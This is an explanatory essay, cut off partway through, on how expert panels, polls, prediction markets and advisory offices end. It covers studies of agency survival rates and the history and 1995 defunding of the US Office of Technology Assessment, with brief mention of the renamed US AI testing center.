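# Why institutions that aggregate judgment disappear, and what this means for AI evaluation and forecasting bodies

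## What these institutions do, and the ways one can end

A judgment-aggregating institution is a standing body or procedure that combines many people's judgments into one published finding, forecast or set of options for others to rely on. Examples include a committee that advises a health ministry on vaccines, a monthly election poll, a market where people bet on the date of a ceasefire, and a parliamentary office that reports on new technologies. The newest examples test AI systems or forecast how fast AI will progress. Each depends on a sponsor, meaning whoever pays for, authorizes or hosts it and can end it, such as a legislature, ministry, university or company. Some of these institutions have lasted for generations, while others closed or became inactive within a few years of their founding.

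### Four ways to combine judgments

An expert panel draws on what its members know and the research they read together. The members argue over drafts until all of them, or nearly all, will sign the wording. Some panels vote, and some print a dissent. The panel produces a written report, often with a statement of how confident it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, works this way on a very large scale. Deliberation lets one member's good argument change everyone's mind, which an averaging formula can't do. It also lets a forceful chair sway the panel, and readers of the report can rarely tell which happened.

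Pollsters ask a sample of people the same question and usually weight the answers to match the population. If adults under thirty make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of those who replied, each young respondent gets a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of about 0.89. Pollsters then report a weighted average with a margin of error. Respondents don't have to know anything about the subject or hear what the others think.

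In a prediction market, people bet money on their beliefs. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if health authorities confirm avian flu in the United States by a set date, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 30 percent expects to gain by buying below 30 cents and selling above it. Trading therefore pushes the price toward some summary of what the traders believe, and observers treat that price as the forecast. Prediction markets work only for questions whose answers somebody can check afterwards.

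When there are few traders, the operator can use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. The most common type has a setting, *b*, that controls how far each purchase moves the price. If *b* is 100 and two possible outcomes start at 50 cents each, a trader who buys fifty contracts on one outcome pays about $28 and moves its price to 62 cents. The operator can lose at most *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, here about $69. Chen and Pennock regard this loss as reasonable for an operator who wants the information. Because of this possible loss, such a market needs a sponsor, as a panel does.

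An advisory office has permanent staff who answer questions from legislators or ministers. Analysts gather studies and interview people with a stake in the answer, outside reviewers criticize the draft, and the staff revise it. The report usually sets out options and the likely effects of each, leaving the choice to the legislator or minister. The best-known example is the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995. Readers can see less of how opinions were combined in a staff report than with any of the other methods, because the analysts use their discretion to decide how much weight each outside opinion gets.

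### Five opinions, several answers

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a bill will pass this year at 5, 15, 20, 50 and 60 percent. The methods above produce quite different results from these estimates.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 30% |
| Median (the middle opinion) | 20% |
| Market price, if traders stake everything they have | 40% |
| Market price, if traders are cautious and equally rich | 30% |
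| Market price, if traders are cautious and the most confident one is six times as rich as each of the others | 45% |
| Poll: share who think the bill more likely than not to pass | 20% |

The 40 comes from a model in the economist Charles Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), which assumes that traders care only about expected profit and that their budgets are unrelated to their opinions. Each trader spends the whole budget on "yes" contracts if the price is below their estimate, and on "no" contracts if it is above. Suppose each of the five has $100. At a price of 40 cents, the two most confident people buy 250 "yes" contracts each, for a total of 500. The other three buy about 167 "no" contracts each at 60 cents, also for a total of 500. Every "yes" has a matching "no", so the market clears. At 30 cents, the same two people would want 667 "yes" contracts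 against 429 on the other side, and the price would rise. In general, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose estimate lies above it, here two in five.

Manski concluded from this that a price *p* shows only that the traders' average opinion lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². A price of 40 cents is therefore consistent with an average anywhere from 16 to 64 percent. The price also does not show how far the traders disagree, which a survey can measure directly.

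Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that cautious people do not stake everything on a small edge. If traders maximize the logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model caution, the price exactly equals their average opinion, weighted by wealth. For other plausible degrees of caution, the price usually stayed within a percentage point or so of the average, provided opinions did not differ too widely. This answers most of Manski's worry, since his traders are the extreme case who do stake everything. The choice of method still matters, however. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while about 62 percent of people in the polls thought Bush the likelier winner. Both figures were sound, because the price estimated the probability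 that Bush would win, while the polls measured how many people thought that probability was above half.

A panel of the same five people might have written "unlikely, but possible", and an advisory office might have published the whole range. Someone has to choose the method before there can be a finding, and anyone who dislikes the finding can dispute that choice.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

A body that others rely on therefore needs both accuracy and legitimacy. Its findings are accurate if they match what turns out to be true. It has legitimacy if those who must live with a finding accept that it had the right and the competence to make it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three grounds for this acceptance. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the body being so familiar that people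 take it for granted. A minister might keep a panel because its advice is useful, because experts ought to have a say, or because nobody has ever thought of doing without it.

The third ground may be the safest. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) compares how shoppers and a food inspector treat the same food company. Shoppers never think about it. The inspector may pass it every year, but its standing with the inspector is less secure because each inspection reconsiders whether it is acceptable. A forecasting body that publishes its own scorecard chooses to be judged repeatedly in the same way.

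Deephouse and colleagues also adopt an older distinction between performance challenges and value challenges. In a performance challenge, critics accept an organization's purpose but say it has not delivered. In a value challenge, they object to the purpose itself, however well the organization has served it, so an organization can lose legitimacy even when its judgments are accurate.

An institution can make inaccurate forecasts and still keep its legitimacy. In November 2007 the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, predicted that the US economy would grow through 2008. A recession began the next month, but the bank kept running the survey as before. Sociologists of organizations have argued since the 1970s that legitimacy protects organizations in this way: when people accept an organization as a proper part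 of society, it does not immediately suffer for poor technical results.

An institution can also lose legitimacy while its forecasts stay accurate, and prediction markets are the clearest example. When the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cancelled a planned market in political and security forecasts in 2003, it still said in its press release that such markets often beat expert opinion. The current American dispute is also over legitimacy. Levy (2026), in *Minnesota's first-in-the-nation law banning prediction markets is halted in federal court*, reports that the state made it a crime to run such a market, and that a federal judge blocked the law days before it took effect. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, calls the markets "gambling, plain and simple." He is objecting to their purpose, so a record of good forecasts would not answer him. The operators argue instead that federal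 law puts them under a single federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and the commission agrees. Courts are divided. Schoenbaum (2026), in *Federal judge lets Utah enforce its anti-gambling laws on the prediction market*, counts rulings against Kalshi, one of the largest operators, in Maryland, Nevada, Ohio, New York and Wisconsin, and rulings for it in New Jersey, Tennessee, Arizona and Minnesota. The states say the markets are mostly used for sports betting, and they have a fair point.

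Research on scientific advice adds another requirement. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, and asked why decision makers use some expert information and leave the rest alone. Salience is the relevance of the information to a choice the user actually faces. Credibility is the user's belief that the information is technically sound, which is not the same as its being right, since few users can check. Legitimacy, in their narrower sense, is the belief that the process was fair and took the user's concerns into account. (The wider sense of legitimacy, which takes in the body's competence, covers both of their last two terms.)

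Their main claim is that each attribute has a minimum, and that high scores on two do not make up for a very low score on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, asked questions that held little interest for its intended readers, the governments party to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of authors, and participants from developing countries then began to question how few scientists from those countries were involved. Raising all three at once is also hard. Involving decision makers helps a body ask the right questions but gives critics grounds to call the science political, and keeping them out has the opposite effects. The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), therefore recommends institutions that work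 on all three together, through regular communication, translation and mediation between experts and users. That advice comes from case studies of environment and development work, and it may apply less well to a market, which has no process for hearing anyone's concerns.

### Eight endings

Four kinds of ending have a recorded date. Lawmakers can repeal the statute that created the body, as Canada's Parliament voted to do in 2012 with the act behind its National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy. They can also defund a body while leaving its legal basis in force, which is how Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. A legal ban makes the activity an offence, as Minnesota's law would have done. Finally, an owner can close a body without any action by lawmakers, as the broadcaster ABC News did when it shut its poll-analysis site, 538, in March 2025.

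The other four endings leave part of the institution in place. A sponsor can replace the members, as the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., did in June 2025 when he dismissed all seventeen members of the federal vaccine committee and appointed others. The authorities can stop a body from publishing. In early 2018 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, withheld its polls on the coming presidential election because the law on "foreign agents" barred it from election work. A body can receive a new name and mission. The US government's AI testing center opened as the AI Safety Institute and is now called CAISSI, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) expands as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Or a larger organization can absorb it, as England's National Institute for Clinical Excellence absorbed the Health Development Agency in 2005.

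Anyone counting closures will tend to miss these last four, for different reasons. After a replacement of members, the committee has the same name, charter and budget as the day before, and a register of public bodies shows no change. The register also shows no change when a body is silenced but its staff still come to work. CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), but a count of closures would not include it.

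Renaming and absorption do leave a trace, but researchers disagree about how to record it. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies and found that scholars count endings in two ways. Those interested in political control treat most restructurings as an end, because each is a deliberate act by a government. One such study, which counted mergers and name changes, found that 58 percent of its organizations had ended within 23 years. Another, which counted the end of an organization's governance structure, found 71 percent. Scholars interested in the organization's own history count only outright disbandment and treat the rest as adaptation, which should produce far fewer endings. *Organizational Demography*, an encyclopedia entry by the same three researchers, proposes a compromise. It uses "termination" for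 abolition, merger or a split, and "transition" for a wider class that also includes absorption and succession under a new name. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement*, treats those three outcomes as competing risks. Most scholars of political control would count the absorption of the Health Development Agency as an end, but under the encyclopedia entry's definitions it is a transition and not a termination.

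Counts of international organizations have the same problem. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, classified international economic organizations since 1950 and judged about 52 percent alive, 10 percent dead and 38 percent "zombies", which keep an office and hold meetings but make little progress on their mandates. A dataset that records only whether an organization exists counts the zombies as alive. One widely used dataset lists a Central American organization as continuously present from 1951 to 1992, although it folded after 1973 and returned under another name only in 1993. Stagnant organizations often rename themselves in the hope of a fresh start, so a new name can be a sign of either decline or renewal.

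Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, suggests measuring an organization's meetings and activities against its own past instead of asking whether it formally exists. Gray adds that a quiet period need not mean failure, because an organization that keeps meeting also keeps its legal authority and institutional memory. This test would detect a pollster that stopped publishing. It would work less well for a committee whose members the sponsor has replaced, since the new members may meet as often and publish as much as the old ones did. An observer has to compare the committee's current members and recommendations with its earlier ones to detect that kind of ending.

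## How long public bodies last, and what predicts their end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common assumption that government bodies never go away. Of 175 organizations that existed inside the US executive departments in 1923, he found that 148 still existed in 1973. The other 27, about 15 percent, had ended. Later researchers, working from fuller lists, have estimated an annual death rate roughly ten times higher.

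### Turning deaths into a yearly risk

The share of bodies that ended means little without knowing how long they were observed. Researchers therefore use the hazard rate, the chance that a body alive at the start of a year ends during that year. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the share still alive after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. In Kaufman's case, 148 of 175 bodies, or 0.846, survived fifty years. The fiftieth root of 0.846 is about 0.997, so the hazard rate is about 0.3 percent a year.

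If a constant share *h* of the surviving bodies ends each year, half of the original bodies will have ended after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*) years. This median life is about 200 years at Kaufman's rate and 13.5 years at a rate of 5 percent.

Lewis (2002) counted differently in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, using the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, to list the 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and following each one year by year. The Office of Technology Assessment, for instance, opened in 1972 and closed in 1995, so it counts as 23 agency-years and one ending. Of the 426 agencies, 251 ended. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

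The list covers 6,550 agency-years, so an agency's risk of ending was about 3.8 percent a year. If Kaufman's 175 organizations had faced that risk, about 25 of them would have survived to 1973. At a steady 3.8 percent, the median agency would last nearly 18 years. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) reports a median of ten years, but that figure counts agencies still operating in 1997 at their age that year, so it understates how long agencies last.

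American federal agencies may be unusually short-lived. Glor (2013) searched for studies of organizational mortality, found 33, and kept the 21 that passed two quality screenings. In those studies, the US federal government had the highest average death rates, though Glor had expected the highest rates among private firms.

### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed the many that opened and closed in between. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced the 63 federal organizations founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. More than half were gone within twelve years.

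The organizations Kaufman followed were durable. Many had existed since the early republic and did the basic work of a state, and the weaker bodies of the same age had died before he began counting. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may have been more vulnerable. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

The two men also meant different things by an ending. Kaufman counted an organization as surviving as long as a recognizable unit carried on without a break, even under another name. Lewis started from the United States Government Manual's list, *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* (1996), and removed the agencies that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger one. He counted as ended those that had changed all three of name, location and function, although some of their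 staff and work continued. So the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration counts as four deaths, because it replaced four narcotics agencies, even though supporters of drug enforcement got what they wanted. Lewis defends this because he is measuring how long an organizational design lasts, not how long government keeps doing the work. His 59 percent therefore overstates how often politicians kill an agency they dislike.

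### Risk by age

Theorists have disagreed about how an agency's hazard rate changes with age. One older view held that agencies are weakest at birth and grow safer as they gain clients and allies. A later view held that the founding coalition protects a new agency, which becomes more exposed as that coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that politicians learn whether an agency is any good mainly from its occasional public failures, and that they wait for this evidence because abolition is hard to undo. The risk should therefore start low, rise as evidence accumulates, and then fall because the remaining agencies have given little cause for complaint.

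The test used a revised version of Lewis's list that left out agencies lawmakers had meant to be temporary. Of the 398 agencies on it, 227 ended. The risk of ending peaked at about five years and then declined. The age of the peak depends on the method. One set of estimates puts it in year two or year five, other models put it between five and twelve, and the article's conclusion gives it as twelve. The evidence is weaker for the early rise than for the later decline, because the estimates for the first and fifth years only just differ statistically.

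Government programs look similar. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked the federal domestic programs founded between 1971 and 2003, counting restructurings as well as terminations. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized the result as a 4 to 5 percent chance that a program ends or changes form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programs would end or change form within ten years.

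The table compares these results. The yearly risks are approximate, and those in the first four rows are the number of endings divided by the total years the bodies existed.

| Study | Bodies followed | Ended | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 alive in 1923, to 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 founded 1946–97 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from a revised list | 227 (57%) | 3.6% |
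| Boin and colleagues | 63 founded 1933–36, to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
| Berry and colleagues | Federal domestic programs founded 1971–2003 | not comparable | 4–5% in the first ten years, including restructurings |

Age explains only part of the gap between the first row and the others. In Carpenter and Lewis's year-by-year estimates, an agency's risk in its fifth year was a little under twice its risk after its twentieth. Kaufman's organizations were much older than that, so their risk may have fallen further, but it would have to fall more than tenfold to go from 3.8 percent to 0.3 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of body he chose and his stricter definition of an ending.

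### A change of party

Lewis argues that agencies never escape the politics that created them. People who lose the fight over founding an agency try again when they win power. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which made forecasts. Its predictions of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, its community survey in Mississippi had annoyed Southern conservatives, and a powerful farm lobby had long opposed it. After Eisenhower took office, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies.

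Lewis used a model in which each condition multiplies an agency's underlying risk of ending by a fixed factor. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. That would raise a 3 percent annual risk to 5 percent and, if it lasted, cut the agency's median life from about 23 years to 13.5. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when control was divided. Lewis calculated that it more than tripled when an agency founded under one party's full control came under the other's.

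Party labels are a crude measure of hostility, so Lewis repeated the analysis with scores of how liberal or conservative each president and House was. A large ideological shift in the White House raised the risk of termination by 46 percent. Berry and colleagues similarly found that programs were most at risk when the partisan make-up of Congress differed sharply from that of the Congress that had enacted them.

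The New Deal bodies don't fit this account well. Democrats founded them, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of those that ended. Several had been set up to relieve the poverty of the 1930s and had no purpose once it eased. Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014, and argues that governments reorganize to remove the protections their predecessors built in. O'Leary (2015) studied the British coalition government's 2010 plan to cut public bodies and found that political turnover made no significant difference to which ones it marked for closure.

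The American finding is solid enough for American agencies. But a president of the other party was in office for 46 percent of the agency-years in Lewis's data, and most agencies survived most of those years. Facing a hostile government is normal for a public body that lasts more than a few years.

### Statutes, boards and independence

The president can abolish an agency created by executive order with another order, but abolishing one created by statute usually takes the agreement of congressional committees, both chambers and the president. Kaufman had found no difference in risk between the two kinds of agency. Lewis, however, found that agencies with a statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those that the executive had created alone, and Carpenter and Lewis estimated their risk at about a third of that of agencies founded by executive order.

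Boin and colleagues also found no effect of having a statute once they allowed for other factors. Before that adjustment, New Deal bodies with a statute had lived 37 years on average up to 2007, compared with 8.5 years for those resting only on an executive or departmental order. Only eight bodies were in the second group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Studies with larger samples deserve more weight.

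The effect of independence on survival is harder to judge. Congress often shields an agency from the president by giving its heads fixed terms, reserving some seats for the other party, or letting its budget request bypass the White House. In his 2004 article, Lewis found that shielded agencies last longer and offered two explanations. Some shields make abolition legally harder. Others keep an agency's policies near what Congress wants, and Congress's views change more slowly than the presidency changes hands. Fixed terms and party balance don't make an agency much harder to abolish, so if agencies with those features outlive the rest, politicians must be sparing them because they find their policies tolerable.

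Among the New Deal bodies, the effect appears to depend on age. Those run by a board or commission were at higher risk than the rest for about six and a half years, and at lower risk after that. Bodies outside any existing department showed the same reversal at about five and a half years. Boin and colleagues conclude that designers should build for adaptation instead of survival. They describe their 1,854 organization-years as enough for robust conclusions, but their estimates are fragile because only 47 organizations ended and one of their models estimates twenty effects from those events. The pattern is worth testing on a larger population, but the figure of six and a half years is too uncertain to plan around.

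Eleven of the 63 bodies in the same study had a sunset clause, a provision that they would expire on a fixed date or when their money ran out. The clause had no detectable effect on how long they lasted. Boin and colleagues speculate that critics may leave a body alone if they think it is about to close anyway.

### Budget pressure

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be closed when the federal budget was healthier, even though politicians nearly always justify closures as a way to save money. They estimated that a budget balance $100 billion better, in 1995 prices, went with a roughly 50% higher risk of closure. Their explanation is that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government must pay severance and relocation, set up whatever takes over the work, and often win over the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. When the energy secretary testified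 against abolishing her department in 1996, she cited an estimate, made for an earlier plan to close it, that the saving would be $3.5 million. She had an obvious interest in a low figure, but the programs would indeed have continued under other departments.

This result is less certain than the one on party. In years of surplus, governments may be merging small agencies into larger new ones. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank and was no longer significant in one of their three models. Their estimates also show more endings when unemployment was high, so a weak economy and a weak budget seem to have opposite effects.

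The argument about costs may not hold for a panel of twelve unpaid experts with a secretary, which has few staff to compensate and often no function that anyone must take over. The British cull came during an austerity drive, and O'Leary found that advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be listed for abolition or merger. This finding comes closest of any in these studies to directly measuring the institutions that concern us, and it suggests that they are easier to remove than the average agency.

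### What the counts leave out

O'Leary's result is valuable because the American studies contain very few institutions that aggregate judgment. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and international bodies. The Office of Technology Assessment is on the list, but nearly all the other bodies on it regulate, spend or administer. The American data include no opinion pollsters, prediction markets or private forecasting groups. Applying the rate of 3.8 percent a year to a vaccine committee is therefore a guess, and probably too low given the British evidence.

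Patashnik points out that people think government programs are immortal because they see Social Security and the interstate highways and have forgotten the dull programs that failed. Lewis makes the same point about old agencies, noting that few people now remember the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board. People who study closures also see a skewed sample, because the closures that left a record are those that caused a quarrel, with hearings, angry editorials and former staff who wrote about it afterwards. A committee that lapsed because nobody reappointed its members leaves almost no record.

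Famous cases therefore over-represent political conflict as a cause of closure. They also lack a comparison group. Suppose that eight in ten well-known closures followed a report that annoyed the sponsor. Such reports would help predict closure if only two in ten surviving bodies had ever published one, but not if eight in ten had. Case histories can show, step by step, how a particular body closed, but not how many surviving bodies published such reports.

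The last gap is in how these studies define an ending. Like any register of closures, they miss bodies that a sponsor has silenced or filled with new members, and they count a body as ended even if it keeps working under a private owner after its formal abolition. Carpenter and Lewis considered agencies that had ended in practice but not in law, but left them out, arguing that such cases are rare and that deep budget cuts often come just before formal abolition anyway. That is plausible for a regulator with a large staff and budget, but much less so for an advisory committee, which has little budget to cut.

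## An office with too few defenders: the US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972 to write technology assessments, which are studies that inform lawmakers about the likely effects of a technology. The office began work in early 1974 and closed on September 29, 1995. It had a statute, overseers from both parties and a good reputation, and Congress was both its sponsor and its client.

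Members of Congress wanted the office mainly because they did not trust the executive branch to advise them. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces the idea to the early 1960s, when federal research spending was rising and committees had to judge programs on the testimony of the scientists who had designed them. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, began proposing an office in 1967 and added a second purpose, early warning of pollution and other side effects. Critics who feared regulation derided the idea as "technology harassment", and the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that nobody could trace all the effects of a technology even in hindsight. In the 1972 House debate, the conservative Republican Delbert Latta objected to a phrase in the committee report that made the office's board sound like a policymaking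 body. The bill's sponsors assured him that the office would supply information and have no power over policy. Kunkle argues that such assurances, and the tight control Congress kept afterwards, turned a planned early-warning system into an agency that answered requests.

### How the office worked

The 1972 act placed the office under a Technology Assessment Board of three senators and three representatives from each party. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed a director for up to six years, who sat with it but had no vote. If the board asked, an advisory council could review the office's work. The council consisted of ten outside experts and the heads of the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004.

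Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. The board could also request one, and so could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. *Science and Congress*, a history of the office in The New Atlantis, describes the next steps. The office asked for the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject so that no powerful chair would be taken by surprise. The board then had to approve the request.

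A small team with mixed training did the work and rarely ran its own experiments. For most studies it held workshops and set up an advisory panel with people from opposing sides. The panel for a 1993 report on the cost of developing drugs included both drug company officials and activists. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a farewell statement in the Congressional Record by the New York Republican Amo Houghton, puts the number of outside advisers as high as 1,500 in some years.

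The finished report went to the committee that had asked for it and, unless it contained secrets, to the public. Few members would read several hundred pages, so the staff also wrote short summaries and a one-page version. A senator once asked John Gibbons, the director from 1979 to 1993, whether the summary could fit on an index card.

The office's reports listed options without recommending any. In 1983, a House committee asked the office about lie detectors. It found no scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. Most reports had no such visible effect, and some members disliked the format. One leading congressman complained to the New York Times that he needed clear advice rather than a list of options.

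In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that this neutrality was a strategy for survival. An expert agency in the executive branch answers to one president and does well by pleasing him, but the office answered to dozens of committee leaders from both parties and would have lost the support of half of them by taking sides.

The office published nearly 750 documents, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. Only a few hundred were full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million by the time it closed.

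Sources disagree about the size of the staff, mostly because they count different things. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress set a limit on staff employees as part of the office's yearly funding, and that limit was 143 from 1985 to 1995. The office reported exactly 143 people until 1991, then 193 the next year and 210 the year after, probably because it had begun to count contractors. The figure of 190 that its supporters used in 1995 seems to include contractors too.

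### Complaints before 1995

In the office's first years, board members placed their own aides on the staff. Daddario, the first director, resigned in May 1977. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man operation". Newspapers reported that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to install an aide, but both men denied it. The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took hiring away from the board. Peterson said one senator had threatened to halve the budget if he did so. He left in early 1979, after a quarrel with another senator over a plan to study population growth and contraction.

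The next complaint came from Jim Sasser, a Democrat in a Democratic Congress, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that set the office's budget. At a hearing in 1979, he said colleagues kept telling him that the office repeated other agencies' studies, that its work was mediocre, and that most of it ended up in a warehouse. He presented these as other people's accusations, but added that they made him doubt the need for the office. A House subcommittee had held oversight hearings in 1977 and 1978 and concluded the opposite, that no other congressional agency could do the job.

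In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro made both kinds of criticism in his book *Fat City: How Washington Wastes Your Taxes*. He wrote that the studies were duplicative, often shoddy and often ignored, and that they always matched Kennedy's opinions. "Always" was an exaggeration, but the events of 1977 had made the charge easy to believe.

The most damaging dispute was over missile defense. In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984, the office published a background paper on shooting missiles down with lasers and similar weapons in space. Ashton Carter, a physicist on contract who later became defense secretary, wrote it without the usual advisory panel. He thought a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to guide public hopes or national policy. The Pentagon and the White House protested. Gibbons asked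 three analysts to review the paper, and they praised it and told him not to withdraw it.

The same year, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*. The report argued that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defense, that Carter had disclosed sensitive information, and that part of the office cared more about discrediting Reagan's program than about balance. It also said that Congress needed such an office and that the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies, and it asked Congress to review the office's procedures.

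Two fuller reports followed, in 1985 and 1988. The 1988 report estimated that a shield would destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to scale back the program. Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Nobody has built the shield Reagan described, though the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build one. The office was right about the lasers, but that did not help it with its critics, because they objected to its motives and to how it had released the first paper.

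Supporters and critics both complained that the studies were slow. A typical assessment took 18 months to two years, and a Congress lasts two years, so a chair who asked for a report in the first spring might receive it just before the next election. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, said that reports had often come out after members had written the legislation. In *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), the last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said his staff gave committees interim reports and testified on unfinished work when asked. Former staff also argued that their subjects, which one compared to termites in the basement, would still be there in the next Congress.

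### The vote to close it

A handful of conservatives tried to end the office's funding in 1993 and failed. Republicans then campaigned on cutting Congress's own spending, and in November 1994 they won both chambers, taking the House for the first time in forty years. Senate Republicans proposed eliminating the office, and Connie Mack of Florida helped lead the effort. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought the office was an unnecessary middleman and wanted members to talk to scientists directly.

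The House leadership never formally appointed its six members of the Technology Assessment Board for the new Congress. The senators kept their seats, so they alone oversaw the office in its last year. Houghton, who expected to become the board's chairman, led the defense of the office.

The House Appropriations Committee gave the office no money for fiscal year 1996. In its report, the committee directed other agencies to take on any work that had to continue, with help from universities and the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered to advise the government. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, argued for closing the office on the House floor. He conceded that it had done a good job and had "good, solid professionals". But he said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office had scientists who could do the same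 work, and Congress could hire contractors for the rest. He also thought the office had strayed into subjects beyond science.

Houghton proposed an amendment to move most of the office's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported it and said it would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget by about a third, from $22 million to $15 million. The House adopted the transfer, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the bill. The Congressional Research Service's own history describes the amendment as having failed, probably because none of it reached the final law.

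The Senate committee rejected the transfer, saying in its report that the two organizations differed in purpose, method and governance, and that a merger would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service. This contradicted Packard, who had called the office dispensable because the research service could do the same work. In the Senate debate, Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued that the other agencies were facing cuts themselves and could not take on such specialized work. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had sat on the board since 1987, said that 58 percent of the office's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at the General Accounting Office, which had itself relied on the office's studies for technical matters.

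On July 27, negotiators from both chambers agreed on a final bill that omitted the office's operating budget and provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure. In *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* (Sternberg), Herdman doubted that Congress could get the same help anywhere else. President Clinton praised the bill's discipline but vetoed it on the grounds that Congress should not fund itself before finishing the rest of the budget. Identical text became law that autumn, after the staff had gone. In their last year they expected to publish 60 to 65 reports, compared with about 50 in a normal year, and they photocopied those they had no time to print.

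### Four explanations

Republicans rarely gave bias as a reason in public, but it is the reason many people suspect most. Granger Morgan, a former staff member, told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that the missile-defense studies were part of the trouble. Gibbons had left in 1993 to become Clinton's science adviser and took several senior colleagues with him. A few former staff members admitted to The New Atlantis that 80 to 90 percent of the office had leaned Democratic. All this made the new majority less inclined to protect the office, and the bias explanation also fits the statistical finding that agencies are in more danger after a change of party. But Republicans controlled the Senate in 1984, the year of Carter's paper, and that year Congress raised the office's staff ceiling from 139 to 143. In 1995 some of the office's best-known defenders were Republicans. Democrats controlled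 both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and did not reopen the office, which is hard to explain if Republican resentment alone kept it shut.

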